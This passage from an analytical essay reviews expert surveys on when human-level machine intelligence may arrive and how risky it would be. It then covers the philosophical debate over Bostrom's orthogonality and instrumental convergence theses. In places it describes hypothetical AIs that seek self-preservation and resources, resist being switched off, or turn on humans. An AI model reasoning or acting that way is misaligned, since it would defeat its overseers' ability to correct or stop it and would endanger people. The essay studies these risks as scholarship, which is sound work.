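2. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, if science continues without major disruption? Respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never".
3. If HLMI exists, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30?
4. If HLMI exists, how good or bad will its long-run impact on humanity be? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

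Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to four groups. The participants in the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki were mostly theorists, many of them sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group, participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, were mostly technical researchers committed to building general AI. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

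| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 13% | 8% |
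| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, while the last two columns are means. The 31% for "bad" and "extremely bad" together is therefore the average probability that respondents gave to those outcomes, not the share of respondents who expected them. Müller and Bostrom apply the 31% figure to the arrival of superintelligence, although they had asked about the impact of HLMI.

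Müller and Bostrom write that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Bostrom himself disagreed with the medians as a forecast because he thought they gave too little weight to late dates.

Respondents could pick more than one research approach. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large data sets (36%). Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on very large data sets with very fast hardware. Many respondents therefore picked approaches that worked, but the ranking would have helped few people identify them in advance.

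### What the averages hide

People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%. On average, they put the combined probability of the two bad outcomes at 36%, compared with 21% among the most-cited authors. If Müller and Bostrom had weighted the four groups equally, the overall figure would have fallen from 31% to about 28%. The Greek researchers and most-cited authors together averaged 20%. The AGI group's median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050.

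It is hard to say which mix would have been right. People who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than others do, but they may also know more about it. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, makes this point in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. It treats the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, roughly two decades in its data, as a probable upper limit on the bias. AI Impacts' page on the Müller–Bostrom survey, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, does not show the gap between the AGI group and the most-cited authors, because it repeats the combined medians in the row for the most-cited authors.

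For the 90% date, 28 respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the median. Those answers should count as later than any year. If all 170 respondents answered, 142 of them named a year, and the median of all 170 answers falls at about the 60th percentile of those years. That would move the 90% date, probably to some way after 2075. The 50% date hardly moves, because only seven people ticked "never" for it. So at least 21 of the 28 thought HLMI would eventually be as likely as not, but doubted that anyone could ever be 90% sure of it.

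Several respondents objected to the questions in comments collected on the PT-AI website as *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Tom Ziemke complained that questions 3 and 4 forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume it, which would make their answers hard to interpret. Mark Bishop suspected that the sample was over-optimistic, and pointed out that someone might expect machines to match humans in several separate professions without expecting one machine to manage most of them. An anonymous respondent wondered whether specialised systems counted, in which case machines might already have reached the target, depending on how finely one divides up professions. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have defined "most".

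### Refusals and a rival poll

Dreyfus refused to take part, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and calling it a waste of time. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the survey's dates are too early. To check this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited group, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. For an even chance of HLMI, the two from the most-cited group gave dates averaging 25 years before their group's median, while the one from Thessaloniki gave a date 55 years after that group's median.

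Müller and Bostrom found no support here for the worry about bias, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. The check could not have settled much either way, because 25 of the 28 still did not reply, and people who shared Dreyfus's view of the questionnaire had little reason to answer another email after an invitation and two reminders.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a rival poll in *MIT Technology Review* to show that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence answered one question about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

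Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that Etzioni had not asked about threats, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited authors who responded to Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, although he was worried about the risk. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk need data.

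Dafoe and Russell seem right that the two polls are compatible on dates. Someone who gave superintelligence a 40% chance within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's categories don't show how likely respondents thought an earlier arrival was, which is most of what a worried person would want to know. The 25% who said "never" are harder to reconcile with the 4% who said the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%, although superintelligence is a more demanding threshold.

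### Later surveys

AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys that also use the abbreviation HLMI but define it more strictly. To qualify, unaided machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon".

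The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

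| Survey | Bar for the machine | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Substitutes for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
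| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The condition in the last row matters because the median expert gave AGI only an 80% chance by 2100. An overall 50% chance of AGI therefore corresponds to the 62.5th percentile of the conditional dates (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is around 2057, given that the panel's 75% date was 2065.

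Over fifteen years of rapid progress, the medians have stayed between 2040 and 2060. A stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) explains some of this. But wording alone can change the answers by more than the difference between any two of these surveys. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* notes that in 2023 the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Every occupation can be considered a complicated task, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Because researchers gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same thing, they probably don't have a settled opinion for a survey to measure.

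The later surveys are better evidence of whether ordinary AI researchers worry. Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have attracted some people and annoyed others. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, kept risk out of the invitation and paid respondents. Only 15% took part, but those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else (5%). A worried minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the figure.

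*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives mean probabilities of 18% for a "bad" outcome and 9% for an "extremely bad" one. The 9% is close to the 8% mean among the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and half the 18% mean across all their respondents. Their sample therefore probably overstated how likely mainstream researchers thought a catastrophe was. The 2023 median for "extremely bad" was 5%, well below the mean. Müller and Bostrom's figures may also be higher than the typical answer, since they published only means for their question about outcomes.

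They may also have overstated the expected speed of takeoff. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's overall figure was 75%, though for a somewhat less demanding milestone, and the most-cited authors they surveyed gave 50%.

### The dates in December 2026

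All four groups' 10% dates have passed, and on a natural reading of the definition, HLMI has not arrived. This is consistent with the forecasts, since a 10% chance by 2022 leaves a 90% chance that HLMI comes later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Many professions also involve physical work.

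In other ways AI is far ahead of what the definition requires. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished "grind", which people can schedule because enough work will get it done, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. His example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved it in November 2026, and the community around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the same month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

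Armstrong was right that the timing of such things is hard to predict. In 2025, a quarter of the expert panel gave AI about a 30% chance or less of solving any of the Millennium Prize Problems (which include the Riemann hypothesis) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 81% or more, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But the distinction between grind and insight now looks less sharp, because people can get some insights by running AI systems for longer.

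In 2011, one respondent to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey expected human-level AI within five years of AI matching the best human mathematicians. Whether that is right depends on how well skill in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, transfers to work where it can't.

The panel has also been too cautious about nearer milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey was over.

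The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

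This is closer to what Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended, because the group builds an explicit model that others can inspect. But the forecasts still depend partly on judgement. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author chose how much weight to give three ways of anchoring the forecast. In the same update, the group found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed that *AI 2027* had predicted.

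Short-term accuracy does not settle the disagreement either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much further AI must go before it can do whole jobs.

If the AI Futures Project is right, the 2012–13 median of 2040 is more than a decade too late. The respondents would still not have been wildly wrong, because a straight line between their 10% date of 2022 and their 50% date of 2040 gives about a 23% chance of HLMI by 2028.

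## Müller's argument about existential risk and the place of the subject in philosophy

The call for papers for the first conference, held in Thessaloniki in 2011, named Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, as a keynote speaker and Bostrom, a philosopher worried about AI's success, as an invited speaker. In his report for *The Reasoner*, Müller noticed "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Introducing the *Minds and Machines* issue a year later, he called this a "now acceptable notion". Bostrom's paper in that issue gave the debate two of its main ideas.

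### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The thesis contradicts people's tendency to assume that a very intelligent machine would want what intelligent people want. Bostrom argues that human minds are a small cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI could care about nothing except counting grains of sand, calculating decimals of pi or making paperclips.

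By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

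The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they wanted.

Bostrom's other idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to favour the same intermediate steps, because those steps help achieve almost any goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources, which largely match Omohundro's "drives". Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything it cared about.

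If orthogonality is true, nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be kind. If convergence is also true, even a machine with a silly goal might interfere with people. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with humans while that produced more digits, and turn against them when it no longer did. Neither thesis gives the probability that anyone will build such a machine.

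### Müller's editorials of 2014 and 2016

In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller argues that a 3% chance of a plane crashing would be reason enough to get off, so a 3% chance of human extinction is reason enough for research, whether or not current AI is on course for superintelligence. The 3% is only an example, and the comparison works because getting off a plane requires little sacrifice, as does some philosophical research. Someone proposing a very burdensome precaution would need better evidence for the probability.

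Müller offers some evidence from his survey with Bostrom. He reports that experts think high-level machine intelligence is more likely than not by 2050. He describes it as intelligence that "surpasses human ability in nearly all respects", but the questionnaire's definition was much less demanding.

By 2014 Müller had also turned against the word "singularity", which he considered "pretty much discredited in academic circles", apart from the debate started by the philosopher David Chalmers. Only one of the 39 papers submitted to AGI-Impacts used the word in its title or subtitle. Müller associated it with fervour, amateurism and Ray Kurzweil's habit of equating intelligence with computing power. He objected to the word and the ideology around it, but he kept writing about the possibility itself, and by 2021 he was using the word again.

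Müller also feared that, because researchers knew very little about what they were assessing, their work might "look more like theological speculation" than science or analytic philosophy. A superintelligence might not be an agent with goals, and he wondered whether anything can have real goals, as opposed to a utility function, without feeling pleasure and pain. If nothing can, people would have moral duties towards any machine with goals. This matters less for whether the machine is dangerous, since a system that merely maximises a score could still take the steps that Bostrom describes.

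In the 2016 book's editorial, Müller saw a divide opening between people who work on the ordinary ethics of AI and people who work on existential risk. He complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with consciousness and mental content in a footnote and left out embodied cognition. But he also thought that critics of AI should learn from its successes, and he wrote that "we need to talk." He agreed with Dreyfus that a monkey climbing a tree is not making progress towards the moon, and with Bostrom that failed predictions do not show that AI will never arrive.

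### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller later went after the argument for existential risk itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
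3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, at a higher level. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without asking whether the goal is any good. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and they argue that keeping one meaning throughout would make one of the premises false.

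If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, orthogonality looks false to Müller and Cannon. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Someone raised to do nothing but make paperclips could come to wonder why. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind far better than ours at practically everything would be unable to do the same.

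The argument could instead use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they represent nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as electricity, money and people. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider "frames" as part of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

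They then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go. They write that the line between what it can and cannot work out "seems to be arbitrary."

The general is an awkward example for their argument. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she revises an instrumental goal but keeps her final one, which is the combination that worries Bostrom. A general who asked whether the war was just would fit their argument better, but a general can be brilliant at winning wars without considering whether they are just.

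Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. First, a defender could say that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reflect on. Human extinction would then be a "risk" only by the defender's own values, and Müller and Cannon want anyone who believes this to say so and justify it. Second, a defender could say that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and not care. They reply that this claim needs its own defence, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs orthogonality. The last point is hard to accept, because a machine that understands ethics perfectly and goes on making paperclips combines great intelligence with a bizarre final goal, so it would be an example of orthogonality.

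They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk, but that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very great damage. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He addresses in turn the four ways Müller and Cannon listed in which a superintelligence might fail to exchange a bad goal for a better one.

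| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that humans can |
| It can, but does not | It will often reflect on instrumental goals; how often it reflects on final ones is an open question |
| It reflects, but never revises its final goal | Nearly right: it revises rarely, and in special situations |
| It revises its goal, but does not act on the new one | No, because an AI's goal simply is what it acts to achieve |

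Most of his argument is about why a machine would rarely revise its goals. Like Omohundro, he expects a machine to judge any such change by the goals it already has, so a paperclip maximiser would usually refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems.

He gives an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it agrees. The maximiser gives up its original goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

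The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not move beyond making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than to maximise paperclips. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

In discussing AlphaGo+++, Müller distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it will not conclude that the idea is true. He applies the same distinction to the statement "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". If utility means games of Go won, the statement is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well see that the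 statement is true and reply "so what".

Most of this would no longer hold if three assumptions were all true: there are objective moral truths, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and every such agent that knows them acts on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three assumptions, and he is sceptical himself.

Even the Tall Order might not save humanity. If morality requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might convert everything, including human brains, into whatever kind of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the Milky Way would be reserved for humanity and almost everything else would be used to maximise pleasure.

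Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, in which an agent's goals change over time and settle at one of a limited number of end points. If orthogonality is right, almost any goal could be an end point, while under the Tall Order there would be only one. In the intermediate case, designers would need to find out which end points are good and start the machine near one of them.

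Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. Someone who gave it a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% otherwise would still estimate the overall risk at 5% or more. His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%, but this rests on his other work, since the reply supports only a probability above zero.

### What is still in dispute

Müller and Cannon also discussed the paper with readers online. They said they were not denying the risk, only looking for a sound argument for it. They had meant that a superintelligence would definitely be out of human control, but granted that the argument might not need this claim. They denied relying on moral realism, though they assumed that reflecting on goals would not give random results. They had no theory of how an agent's goals fit together, and allowed that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything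 at all.

This last concession supports much of Häggström's argument, since the immovable goal could be paperclips. The charge of equivocation also looks weaker. A machine is dangerous because it has a broad understanding of means, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence already covers. Müller and Cannon read orthogonality as implying that the machine cannot consider moral claims, but Bostrom's thesis is about an agent's final goals and doesn't limit what it can consider.

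Neither paper settles whether a thorough enough understanding of ethics would change what an agent wants. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, Hume denied it, and philosophers still disagree.

It is also unclear whether real AI systems will have fixed final goals. Häggström's machine measures everything in paperclips because he stipulates that it does. Müller and Cannon write that people who argue this way need to give a more detailed account of instrumental intelligence in actual machines, beyond the standard theory of rational choice. This is probably their best point, but it offers little reassurance, because a machine that can revise its goals might revise them for the worse.

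### Müller's more recent views

Müller (2025) argues in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* that any rational agent considers both the problems AI causes now and those it may cause later. People would have to choose between them only in what he calls an "ethical singularity", a situation so unusual that one option has to take priority. He thinks the only serious argument for having to choose assumes that the longer term is ethically very different. It also assumes "ethical fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a large benefit that is nearly certain. He finds little support for either assumption and recommends the "normal balance" of expected utility.

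Expected utility alone does not avoid fanaticism. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ future lives is worth a million lives in expectation, so on a simple count it beats saving a thousand people for certain. To avoid that result, Müller would have to dispute the numbers, cap the value of future lives or ignore very small probabilities. His plane example doesn't have this problem, because 3% is not a tiny probability and he used the example to justify some research, not to put everything else aside.

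In 2026, Müller also revised *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, his widely used survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2020 version, he had introduced the topic as a possible superintelligence "leading to a 'singularity'". The new section is titled "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". In it, he covers the argument he made with Cannon in one sentence and adds that other philosophers have defended orthogonality.

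Müller now thinks that if progress continues at the pace of early 2026, AI will change society as fundamentally as the industrial revolution did. He leaves open whether AI is on course for general intelligence, but says that the arguments for existential risk become more urgent the closer it gets. He also cites Herman Cappelen and two co-authors, who argue that people dismissing extinction scenarios rely on equally speculative "survival stories". Müller writes that philosophers who reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong".

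### Did PT-AI bring AGI risk into philosophy?

PT-AI helped make AGI risk respectable in philosophy, but it did not introduce the topic. Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. The same year, the proceedings of a European conference on computing and philosophy included Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence". In 2012 Springer published the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose editors included James Moor, one of the Thessaloniki keynote speakers. Müller's encyclopedia entry dates the first conference on AI ethics to 2012, referring to AGI-Impacts, which was not part of the PT-AI series.

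The best evidence for PT-AI's influence is Bostrom's paper. It passed anonymous peer review and appeared alongside work by Dreyfus in an established journal. Häggström credits it with the first formal statement of the orthogonality thesis, and Müller's encyclopedia entry still quotes the thesis from it. But Bostrom could presumably have published it elsewhere, and he restated the thesis two years later in *Superintelligence*. When Müller explained in 2016 why the idea of existential risk from AI had spread, he named that book and public warnings by Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell.

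The download figures come from the organiser and don't show how many readers were philosophers. PT-AI puts the Springer volume from Thessaloniki at about 15,000 downloads a year, but few of its papers are about catastrophic risk. Müller counted about 20,000 downloads of the AGI-Impacts journal issue in its first year, and reported that three of the journal's five most-downloaded papers came from it.

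The later programmes suggest there was no lasting effect on the series itself. No talk or poster title in PhAI's 2025 book of abstracts is about existential risk. One abstract, by Rayane El Masri and Aaron Snoswell, is about alignment and proposes using the ethics of care in training language models. Their paper is also listed as a poster, as is one other on alignment. Kris Goffin's talk, "Fear Bots: Should we be afraid of proto-fearful AI?", is about whether a machine could have something like fear, not about existential risk.

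Some of the work may have moved to mainstream philosophy journals. According to Müller's encyclopedia entry, journals that used to ignore AI now publish papers on it, so an author with a good argument about superintelligence needs a specialist conference less than Bostrom did in 2011.
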